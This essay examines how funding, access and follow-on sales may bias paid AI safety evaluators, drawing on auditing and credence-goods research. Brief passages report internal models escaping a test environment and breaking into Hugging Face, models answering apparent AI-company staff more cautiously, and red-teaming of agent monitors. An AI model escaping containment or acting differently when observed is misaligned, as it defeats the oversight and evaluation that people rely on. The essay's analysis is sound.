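# How a paid AI assurance industry may skew its own estimates of risk

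## Who assesses AI risk for a living, and who pays them

AI assurance is paid or funded work in which outsiders test, audit or certify an AI system or its developer, the company that built it, and report on the risk. An evaluator is any person or body that does this work, from a small charity that tests new models for dangerous abilities to a large accounting firm. Customers, insurers, regulators and members of the public are relying parties, meaning that they act on an evaluator's report without being able to check it. Many evaluators get their income from someone with a stake in their findings, so relying parties have reason to ask whether that income influences the findings.

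On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on the safety of the most capable ("frontier") models. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies already did some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The accord has four layers of oversight, which Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes at length. Under the accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

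The deadlines came on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody had announced a means of enforcing it.

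The accord also doesn't define a qualified auditor or independence, and it has no rule on conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) points out this gap in *Schellman CEO*, and an executive at the audit firm A-LIGN similarly calls for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both writers' firms sell audits. Each developer picks and pays its own auditor, an arrangement called auditee pays. The auditor has the fairly narrow task of judging whether the controls "are operating as intended", which can be true even if the model remains dangerous.

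Legislators have added to the demand for outside assessment. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its requirements, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers outside evaluation, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) records. Developers' own policies have given them more discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25% on third-party replication of its tests. OpenAI had committed to work with third parties only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

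### The kinds of evaluator

Five broad kinds of organisation do this work, and some firms belong to more than one.

| Kind | What it supplies | Who usually pays | Who relies on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-profit evaluator | Tests of dangerous abilities and behaviour | Donors, sometimes developers | Developers, governments, the public |
| Commercial red-teamer | Deliberate attacks on a model and its safeguards | Developers, and companies that deploy AI | The client, and its customers |
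| Accounting or certification firm | An opinion or certificate that controls meet a standard | The company under assessment | Customers, boards, insurers |
| Compliance consultancy | Advice on meeting laws and standards | The company that must comply | The client, and indirectly its regulators |
| Government institute | Tests of models, advice to officials | Taxpayers | Governments, developers, the public |

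Few organisations specialise in assessing frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives as examples four private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them, SecureBio works on biological threats, and Irregular tests security. Most assessment so far has examined what models can do, and much less has examined developers' security and governance. Evaluators have seldom had access to developers' live internal systems.

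Developers want different things from outside assessors, which is easy to miss when a public document credits only "external testing". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the outsider examines the developer's own work, perhaps by rerunning its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from the results. For robustness, the outsider applies its own methods, including attacks. In supplementation, the outsider designs a test in a field where the developer lacks expertise, or provides extra staff in a busy period. The forum acknowledges that supplementation has less to do with evaluating claims about safety. It also reports that few organisations can do rigorous assessments, and that results are hard to compare because technical standards for capability tests are missing.

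Accounting and certification firms assess the same developers by their own traditional method, which is to examine controls. They often produce SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how a technology supplier protects the data and systems in its care. The American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and a company called AIUC have begun to pair the SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The package includes quarterly technical tests, and Desai calls it a promising step.

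Compliance consultancies sell help with following the rules, and are often part of the same firms as the auditors. A month after the signing, the accounting firm EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which advises company directors on how to oversee AI more actively. One of the four writers is a partner in risk consulting, and EY also sells audits and cybersecurity services. Such a firm could audit one developer's controls and advise another on building them, or do both for the same client where no independence rule forbids it.

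Government institutes have no such client, but there are limits to what they can promise. UK AISI, the British institute, describes independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Some practitioners fit none of these categories. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that he has audited around 30 AI companies, in a field that still has no standard for a rigorous audit.

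### Where the money comes from

The most obvious source of income for evaluators is fees from developers. The developer generally also decides when to bring in the evaluator and how thorough the work should be, which gives it influence beyond the fee itself.

Free access to models is a form of compensation for evaluators. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants them access, and running a large model many thousands of times is expensive. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote particular findings through the access they grant and the results they feature. An evaluator that refuses every fee may still lose its access, and with it the early results that make its work useful to governments and donors.

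Donations support much of the non-profit work. The charity Founders Pledge granted $200,000 to Apart Research for a team that tests whether models manipulate people. It also gave money to another research group, FAR.AI, for similar evaluations. Both groups' results are meant for the EU's AI Office, so a private donor is paying for evidence that a public regulator will rely on.

The best-known large donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its call for proposals on capability evaluations explains that developers have promised to pause or add safeguards when models reach certain thresholds, and that these promises depend on good measurements. A newsletter, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, puts this donor's spending on AI safety research since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40 per cent of the funding it could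 track. That figure covers all AI safety research, so evaluators may depend on this donor more or less than it suggests. Philanthropic funding can also disappear. The same newsletter estimates that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes replacing it with a pooled fund from developers.

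Governments fund evaluators in more than one way. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* sorts evaluations into those that a government develops itself, those it develops with contractors, those that third parties develop on grants, and those that AI companies develop themselves. A private firm may therefore be paid by a government on one project and by an AI developer on the next.

The remaining source of income is follow-on work. A security firm that finds a vulnerability in a client's systems may offer to fix it, and a consultancy that finds a client unready for a new law may offer a programme to prepare for it. An assessor that also earns money from fixing the problems it reports is a remedy seller. A remedy seller can offer assessments cheaply, or even for free, if enough clients then buy the repair.

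### A count of who tests and who funds

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that describes what the model can do, how they tested it and what risks they see in it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, mapped every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation responsible, and then mapped those organisations to their funders.

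The study counted 519 evaluations, of which 68% were internal to the developer. The remaining 166 or so were done by outside evaluators, a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators recur in the cards of different developers, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps it. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports the outside evaluators. The study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

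As the study acknowledges, these numbers describe only the network that evaluators and funders choose to disclose. Undisclosed fees would not appear. The count of evaluations also treats an afternoon's check the same as a month of testing. And because developers write the cards, the numbers leave out a good deal of outside work that developers did not commission or did not mention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 248 third-party sources alongside 186 of the developers' own release reports, and found the developers' reporting on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact sparse and often superficial.

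The study shows that the same few funders recur, which one might expect in any young field with few specialists. It did not test whether verdicts differ from funder to funder, so it is better evidence that evaluators depend on those funders than that their estimates are skewed. Because developers do most of the measuring themselves (the 68%) and have the most direct interest in the answer, an outside evaluator with some bias could still be an improvement.

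### Bias, error and scope

Understatement is reporting a risk as lower than the assessor's evidence supports, and overstatement is reporting it as higher. Neither term implies intent. A tired analyst who gives a paying client the benefit of every doubt understates the risk, even without meaning to.

A red-teamer is an evaluator who attacks a system on purpose to find out how it fails. Suppose a red-teamer makes 100 attempts to get a model's help with a cyberattack and succeeds in eight. If the red-teamer reports only three successes after dismissing five doubtful cases that should have counted, the report understates the risk. If the red-teamer reports three because a faulty script lost five results, that is an honest mistake. And if the client asked for attacks in English only, and three of those succeeded while attacks in other languages would have succeeded far more often, the report is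 accurate but its scope, meaning what the assessment was asked to cover, is narrow.

A reader who sees only the number three cannot tell these cases apart, but can learn more from many reports together. If *r* is the risk that the evidence supports and *x* is the risk an assessor reports, the report's error is *x* − *r*, and the bias of a group of assessors is the average of their errors. As reports accumulate, independent mistakes tend to cancel because they fall on both sides of zero, but a bias remains.

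Even so, a lasting error need not come from money. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported in August 2026 that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they appear to be dealing with, and answer people who seem to work at AI companies somewhat more cautiously. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko. But a tester who seems to work at an AI company could underestimate the danger every time, whoever paid for the test. Attributing an error to the payer requires comparing tests that use the same method but have different payers.

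A report can also mislead through its scope, even if every sentence in it is true. The British institute has stated that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* cites that statement to argue that regimes built on such tests put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since development continues until somebody demonstrates a danger. A customer who misses the caveat may assume that a favourable result on a few risks covers all of them. If the developer sets the scope, it can also steer the evaluator away from the worst risk, and the evaluator's figures will still be correct.

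An assessor has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose by what it reports. Examples include a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design and a charity whose donors give because they fear the technology. An assessor can have a conflict for years without distorting a finding, so proof of a conflict does not prove that the assessor has understated or overstated a risk.

Some people expect payment to push estimates of risk down, because developers choose their assessors and would like good news. Others expect it to push estimates up, because companies that sell remedies and organisations that depend on concern about AI benefit when the danger looks large. Members of the assurance professions tend to answer that an assessor with a reputation to lose and standards to meet will resist pressure in either direction. Developers' interests complicate all three positions. Leicht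 argues that developers have used somewhat alarming results about their models' capabilities to their own advantage. If so, a paying client might welcome a high estimate of what its model can do and a low estimate of how often its safeguards fail.

The size of any bias from fees is a separate question from its direction. A regulator could tolerate fees that shift an estimate by a few per cent. But if fees turn failures into passes, the auditors that six companies are due to hire by the end of December will be of very little use to the people who rely on their findings.

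## The case that developer-paid evaluators understate risk

Most critics of having developers pay their own evaluators expect the arrangement to make AI systems look safer than they are. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, sets out the reasoning most fully. It argues that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this rule isn't enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or continued access to the developer's models depends on favourable findings. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues expect much the same in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which compares auditing regimes in nine industries. They describe auditors selected by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection", and say that those appointed by a public body have to do good work to be chosen again. Both descriptions summarise the literature on auditing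 and are not based on measurements of AI evaluators.

A developer can influence its evaluators through future fees, access to its models, its choice of evaluators, and the terms on which they work. All of these except fees can also influence evaluators who take no money from the developer.

### What a harsh report costs

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model is more dangerous than the developer had hoped. It can report this accurately, or it can shade the report by deliberately understating the risk. Let *p* be the chance that an accurate report loses the client, and *V* the value of that client's future business. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes the shading, and *C* what exposure would cost the evaluator in lawsuits, lost clients and reputation. If a shaded report always keeps the client, an evaluator that cares only about money gains from shading when

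*pV* > *qC*

In an invented example, a harsh report brings a 30% chance (*p*) of losing a client worth $4 million (*V*), so the expected loss from honesty is $1.2 million. If outsiders expose understated risk 5% of the time, and exposure costs the evaluator $15 million (*C*), the expected loss from understating risk is $750,000. The evaluator comes out $450,000 ahead by understating risk, and it stops gaining only when the chance of exposure reaches *pV*/*C*, or 8%.

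That break-even rate moves a good deal with the evaluator's circumstances:

| Situation | Expected loss from an accurate report | Cost of exposure | Break-even chance of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | $1.2 million | $15 million | 8% |
| The client is worth only $1 million | $0.3 million | $15 million | 2% |
| The client would also buy $4 million of consulting | $2.4 million | $15 million | 16% |
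| The evaluator has only $6 million to lose | $1.2 million | $6 million | 20% |

The consulting row resembles Arthur Andersen's position at Enron. The accounting firm earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company and about $27 million from consulting for it, so an honest audit put the consulting income at risk as well as the audit fee. The last row matters because frontier AI evaluators are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20 in January 2026. A small organisation cannot lose more than it has, so a large penalty deters it less than the nominal sum suggests.

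The second row shows why auditors in other fields try not to depend on one client. Their rules typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there are so few frontier developers that a specialist in testing their models would struggle to stay below that limit. Tech Policy Press adds that an evaluator's staff may have personal stakes. Some may come from AI companies and hold shares they can't yet sell, and some may later take jobs at companies they assessed.

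Nobody knows how likely an AI evaluator is to be caught understating risk, but there are reasons to think the chance is low. Catching a shaded report usually requires someone else to repeat the test, and evaluators often leave out the details of prompts and settings needed to do that. The model may also have changed by then. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months. If a danger comes to light later, the evaluator can plausibly say that its testers looked for it and missed it, since finding nothing serious in a test never proves that nothing serious is there.

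The inequality leaves out conscience and uses *C* alone to represent the whole value of a good reputation, which could be very large for an evaluator that hopes to work for decades. It also treats shading as a single decision, when most shading would be a matter of degree. An evaluator takes a big risk of exposure if it turns a clear failure into a pass, but hardly any if it counts a few ambiguous results in the client's favour. Fees are therefore more likely to produce many small concessions than outright false certificates.

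### Access as a form of payment

Evaluators that take no fees still depend on access to models. A charity might, for example, test unreleased models for free and receive $3 million in donations because its inside access lets it report results early. If publishing unwelcome findings has a 30% chance of ending that access, and the donations with it, reporting them honestly has an expected cost of $900,000. The same inequality applies, with the value of access in place of *V*.

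An evaluator that loses a developer's business can look for other clients to replace the fee, but it can't get access to that developer's unreleased models anywhere else. Capping revenue from any one client or fixing the fee in advance doesn't reduce this dependence on the developer for access.

A developer can also reduce access without refusing it. It may give evaluators a few days instead of a few weeks, set a low limit on queries, or provide only the finished product when they need a version without safeguards to see what the model could do at worst. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists complaints about such limits and about models that developers changed during a test, but doesn't allege that developers do these things as punishment. An evaluator whose queries slow down after a critical report would find it hard to tell retaliation from a shortage of computing power, and that uncertainty may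 be enough to make it careful about criticizing the developer.

Researchers who test public products without an invitation avoid some of this dependence, but according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that developers control the terms whether they pay for an evaluation or merely agree to one.

There is little direct evidence that assessors soften reports to keep their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* states that assessors "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access, and where published sources are lacking, it relies partly on its contributors' experience. Several contributors work for organisations that need developers' cooperation, so they know the pressure first-hand, and they had little to gain by casting doubt on their own reports. But they describe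 an incentive and don't identify a softened report.

### Shopping among honest evaluators

Shopping means approaching several evaluators and using only the most favorable verdict. It biases what the public sees even if every evaluator honestly reports what it found. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009).

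Suppose the true risk of a model is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Three evaluators measure it independently, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Each evaluator is unbiased, and about two-thirds of their reports would fall between 40 and 60. If the developer publishes all three, their average is 50 in the long run. If it publishes only the lowest, the expected figure is

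50 − 0.846 × 10 ≈ 41.5

where 0.846 is the number of standard deviations by which the lowest of three independent draws falls below the mean on average. With two evaluators to choose from, the published figure averages 44.4, and with five it averages 38.4.

The effect on whether a model passes is larger. If the pass mark is a score of 40 or less, one honest evaluator would wrongly pass this model about 16% of the time. With three such evaluators, the chance that at least one would pass it is about 40%.

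The bias is proportional to the spread of the evaluators' errors, so a developer gains most from shopping when experts disagree. If the standard deviation in the example were 20, the lowest of three reports would average about 33. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that sellers of complicated securities gain from shopping for the same reason, and that more competition between raters would increase the bias by giving sellers more ratings to choose from. Evaluators of frontier AI disagree partly because they use different assumptions about attackers, different scoring rules and different standards for a pass.

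The assumption that evaluators' errors are independent is doubtful. AI evaluators are few and often use similar methods, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors were 0.75, a developer shopping among three evaluators would lower the published figure by only about 4 points instead of 8.5. But publishing every report would not remove the mistakes the evaluators share.

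A reader who knew that the developer had commissioned three reports and published the lowest could add the 8.5 points back. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, ratings mislead investors who don't make this correction. People who rely on AI evaluations usually can't make it, because the contracts are confidential and developers sometimes don't disclose who tested a model.

A developer can shop for a lenient evaluator by reading evaluators' earlier reports, or talking to several of them about their methods, and hiring the one that seems mildest. This is cheaper and easier than buying three full assessments of a frontier model in the few weeks before a launch, when there may not be three qualified evaluators available. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators who expect this shopping have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business, as happened when banks shopped for ratings before the 2008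 financial crisis. Even if no evaluator becomes more lenient, those with stricter methods will get less work, and over time the typical report will come from a milder firm.

### Scope, time and publication

Even a developer that hires a single, strict evaluator has a say in what that evaluator examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AI evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts that developer and evaluator negotiate case by case, and that the public rarely sees the terms on scope, access and publication. The developer does most of the testing itself, so it often knows where a model is weakest before it writes the contract. Staff with a launch date to meet have reason to prefer a manageable list of questions, even if they don't intend to hide anything. Developers' own safety teams have faced pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early.

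Time limits have a similar effect. Suppose a model has one severe flaw, and a skilled tester has a 10% chance of finding it on any given day. The tester has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of finding it within six days and an 89% chance within 21 days. Shortening the test makes a clean report more likely without making the model any safer, so the error is always toward understating risk.

Evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks to do their work. In the summer of 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's internal models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recounts that the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated much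 of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Careful readers can allow for these limits because they are public, but people who learn only that outsiders investigated the incident won't know about them.

Control over publication gives the developer another way to make risk look smaller. It may allow a detailed report, a summary, a bare statement that a review took place, or nothing at all. Some secrecy is legitimate, since nobody should publish instructions for getting a model to help make a biological weapon. But if a developer can also remove findings because they are embarrassing, it can keep the mild results and drop the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and indicates whether the missing parts matter to its conclusions.

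The question has become more pressing since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings followed almost at once. Deeper access should help evaluators understand risk more accurately, but the public benefits only from what their contracts allow them to disclose.

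### Bias that the evaluator does not notice

Many people could not in good conscience slant a report on purpose. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein, Don Moore and Philip Tetlock, who study judgement in organisations, have argued since the 1990s that auditors more often go wrong without knowing it. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein put the claim most strongly in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), where they argue that even honest auditors reach biased conclusions when the company they audit hires them, pays them and can fire them.

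The process they describe can bias an auditor who never decides to please anyone. In an ordinary audit, the client proposes a figure and the auditor decides whether it is acceptable, seldom drawing up accounts from nothing. Starting from the client's figure, the auditor thinks of arguments for it more readily than arguments against it, and interprets unclear evidence in its favor. Once the auditor has approved something, objecting to it later would mean admitting a mistake, so it becomes easier to approve the next thing as well.

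Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. For each case, the auditors decided whether the company's proposed accounts complied with the rules. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in the company. The cases were otherwise identical. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037).

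A single line about who had hired them was enough to sway trained professionals, even though no real client or fee was involved. The participants also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, both groups rejected most of the accounts. When the auditors gave their own valuations, those told they worked for the company were again more generous, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

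A second experiment in the same paper tested whether people believe their own biased estimates. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public, who played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if it was close to the valuation by a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. When asked how far their role had moved their estimates, both groups gave average answers of less than $1 million. They knew they might be biased but not by how much, so they couldn't correct for it even to earn the bonus.

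In the experiment, some agents received a flat fee, some received a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for further business. The type of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates, but whom they worked for did, which is evidence against blaming fees alone. With only 56 agents across all the groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment. But if the result is right, a flat fee won't protect an evaluator's judgement while the developer remains its client.

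The research supports a weaker claim than the one made in 1997, that auditors find it "psychologically impossible" to stay objective. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, which was designed to test that claim, calls it "extreme". A rise in approvals from 21% to 29% is a worrying bias, but many auditors still refused to approve.

AI evaluators probably have at least as much room for unnoticed bias as accountants do. They must decide whether a half-successful attack counts as a success, whether a test resembles real use, and how dangerous a capability has to be before it matters, often without a written rule. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and developers' staff come from the same small pool and often share friends and opinions. Moore and colleagues found only weak support for friendship adding to the bias. In a third experiment,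 agents who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients were not significantly more biased than agents who never met them. Years of working in the same circles may bias people more than a few minutes of conversation, but the study can't show that.

### When a developer wants bad news

The main objection to this argument is that developers also want to learn of real dangers. A flaw that an evaluator finds before launch usually costs the developer less than one that criminals or journalists find afterwards. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. The British and American government institutes have also found problems before release that developers then fixed. Companies have long paid penetration testers to break into their computer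 systems and explain how they did it. A tester who finds nothing may look like poor value, so the hope of repeat business can encourage testers to find more.

The objection holds when the developer would suffer most of the harm and can fix the problem at a reasonable price. Suppose a flaw has a 20% chance of causing $100 million of damage, of which the developer would bear a tenth. The expected damage is $20 million, but the developer's share is only $2 million. If a repair costs $1 million, the developer gains by finding and fixing the flaw. If the only remedy is a delay that costs $5 million, the developer loses $3 million by delaying, although society as a whole would be $15 million better off. The developer then has reason not to want a report that might force the delay, particularly if it has publicly promised to pause when a model proves too dangerous.

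How much a developer wants the truth therefore depends on the kind of danger being evaluated. Developers have strong reasons to want accurate findings about theft of their models, or about agents that might damage their own systems. Their incentive is weaker for harms that would fall mostly on strangers, such as help with a biological attack, unless legal penalties or public anger would hurt the developer too. The incentive also depends on who within the company hires the evaluator. A security team that has to repair the flaws wants to learn of as many as possible, but a product team with a launch date may prefer that the evaluator report few.

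Even a developer that wants to know all the risks may not want outsiders to know them. Penetration testers can be blunt largely because their reports are private. A developer might ask its evaluator for a frank report for its engineers and a gentler one for customers, and the gentler one could be of little use even if the frank one was excellent. Under the White House accord, the reports go to a committee of the developer's own board, whose members have good reason to want an accurate account of the dangers but much less reason to want customers, insurers and regulators to read it.

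## The case that people who sell safety work overstate risk

A penetration tester who also sells repairs has a reason to exaggerate the flaws they find. So does a consultancy that assesses a company's AI systems and then offers a programme to make them safe. Economists have studied this incentive for fifty years in car repair and medicine, where it is easier than in AI to find out what the customer needed.

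### Diagnosis and repair from the same firm

A driver whose mechanic has replaced the engine can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have fixed it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such services credence goods, which customers have to take on trust even after paying. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, say the problem arises because the seller knows much more than the customer about what is wrong, and because having one firm do both the diagnosis and the repair is cheaper than using two. Darby and Karni argued that under these conditions customers will keep being prescribed more than they need, even when sellers compete. Chiu and Karni modelled two rival repair shops whose customers could seek a second opinion at some cost, and found no equilibrium without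 fraud.

How a dishonest seller cheats depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, consider a garage that gets paid only if the car works afterwards. If the customer can't see what the mechanic did, the garage makes the most money by doing a cheap repair and charging for an expensive one, which is called overcharging. If the customer asks to see the old parts, the garage has to do the expensive repair to charge for it, so it recommends work the car doesn't need, which is called overtreatment. A third kind of cheating, undertreatment, is doing a cheap repair on a car that needs an expensive one.

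Clients of AI consultancies can often see that the consultancy installed a monitoring tool, wrote the policies and trained the staff, but they can't easily tell whether the risk justified all that work. The theory predicts overtreatment in this situation, and a consultancy that recommends needless safeguards will usually have to overstate the risk to justify them. When the work leaves less evidence, as with hundreds of hours of manual testing, overcharging is the bigger worry.

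Dulleck and Kerschbamer also set out when a market keeps experts honest. Customers must be alike, they must in effect be committed to the repair once they have a diagnosis, and they must be able to verify which repair they got or hold the seller liable for an inadequate one. Sellers then do best by setting prices that remove the temptation to cheat. A garage that earns the same profit on every repair has no reason to recommend the expensive one, and customers who understand this will prefer it. AI consultancies are far from meeting this standard. Their clients differ greatly, and a six-month safety programme probably earns them far more than writing a letter to say that all is well.

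The prediction of overtreatment is also weaker for AI systems than for cars. A driver soon notices that a car still won't start, but a company may rely on an inadequate safeguard for years without noticing, because serious failures are rare. A consultancy could therefore get away with selling too little as well as too much. Even in car repair, the evidence is mixed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated more than half of repairs were unnecessary. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024), however, cites field experiments that point to undertreatment rates of around 75%, and links poor service partly to a lack of skill.

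### A test on 180 dentists

To measure overtreatment directly, researchers need a customer whose needs they already know. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) used a man in his twenties with slight decay in the enamel between two teeth. Under Swiss guidelines, dentists should leave such decay alone, and four dentists who helped with the study each agreed that he needed no filling. In 2016 he visited 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich, gave them all the same X-ray and asked for a check-up.

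Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended needless fillings, ranging from one to six each. Their estimates for the work averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550. Together they chose at least 13 different teeth to fill.

The best evidence that money played a part comes from the dentists' waiting times. Those who recommended fillings could offer a first appointment after about six working days on average, against almost ten for those who didn't. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the chance that a dentist would recommend a needless filling, as one would expect if dentists with free time were looking for work. Practice owners, who keep the profits, were more likely to recommend fillings than employees, although that result was only weakly significant. The number of competitors nearby made no significant difference. On half of the visits, the patient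 mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to an online service for another diagnosis. This made little difference, as 27% of those dentists recommended fillings, against 29% of the others.

Gottschalk and colleagues can't rule out honest mistakes. Less able dentists may have both fewer appointments and poorer judgement. Because the patient needed no treatment, the dentists could only err by recommending too much. The opposite test would have been unethical, because it meant leaving a patient without treatment he needed. The experiment is good evidence that needless recommendations are common, and weaker evidence that spare capacity causes some of them, but it doesn't establish that dentists recommend too much treatment more often than too little. Nearly three-quarters of the dentists recommended no treatment, although they could have sold it to a stranger.

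If AI consultancies behave like the dentists, clients should be most wary of firms that hired for demand that hasn't arrived. Firms may also oversell more when the buyer is spending someone else's money. Gottschalk and colleagues mention two other field experiments, in which taxi drivers in Greece overtreated passengers more often when an employer was paying, and computer repairers charged insured customers more. A compliance manager who buys AI safety advice is also spending an employer's money, and may be blamed if something goes wrong.

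### What an overstated report earns

The inequality for understatement has a mirror image. Let *s* be the extra chance of selling follow-on work if the assessor overstates the risk, and *F* the profit on that work. As before, *q* is the chance that somebody exposes the distortion and *C* is what exposure would cost. An assessor that cares only about money gains from overstating the risk when

*sF* > *qC*

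In a hypothetical example, an assessor that overstates a risk has a 40% chance of winning follow-on work worth $2 million and a 2% chance of being exposed, which would cost it $10 million. The expected gain is $800,000 and the expected loss is $200,000, for a net expected gain of $600,000. Overstating the risk would remain profitable until the chance of exposure reached 8%.

The low chance of exposure is plausible because the client usually buys the remedy. If nothing bad happens afterwards, the assessor can credit the remedy, and few clients will remove a safeguard to test whether they needed it. But the example favors the theory by counting the whole $2 million as gain. If the firm keeps a quarter of that as profit, its expected gain falls to $200,000 and overstating the risk is no longer profitable. The expected gain also falls to $200,000 if an accurate report would have had a 30% chance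 of selling the work, since overstatement then adds only ten percentage points.

The calculation also leaves out the business an assessor could lose by annoying the client. If the client dislikes bad news as much as the developer in the earlier example, a harsh report would lose the assessor an expected $1.2 million in business, more than the $800,000 it could hope to gain from selling the remedy. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Toffel, 2017) treats the sale of other services as a reason for paid monitors to downplay problems. A firm that hopes to sell tax advice or general consulting needs the client's goodwill, but to sell repairs it also needs the client to believe that something is broken.

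Californian garages had both motives. The state required most drivers to have their cars' emissions tested every two years, and private garages did the tests and could sell repairs to the drivers whose cars failed. Over 90% of the cars that failed went back to the same garage for their next test, so failing a car seemed profitable. Yet Hubbard (2001) reports in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that the inspectors helped cars pass. When state officials tested randomly chosen cars at the roadside, about 40% failed, but the private garages were more lenient and failed only about 20%.

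The garages were lenient to protect their future business. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and Hubbard calculated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $47 a month in inspection profits. Dealership inspectors showed no such leniency toward newer cars whose repairs were covered by warranty, presumably because a failure cost the driver little.

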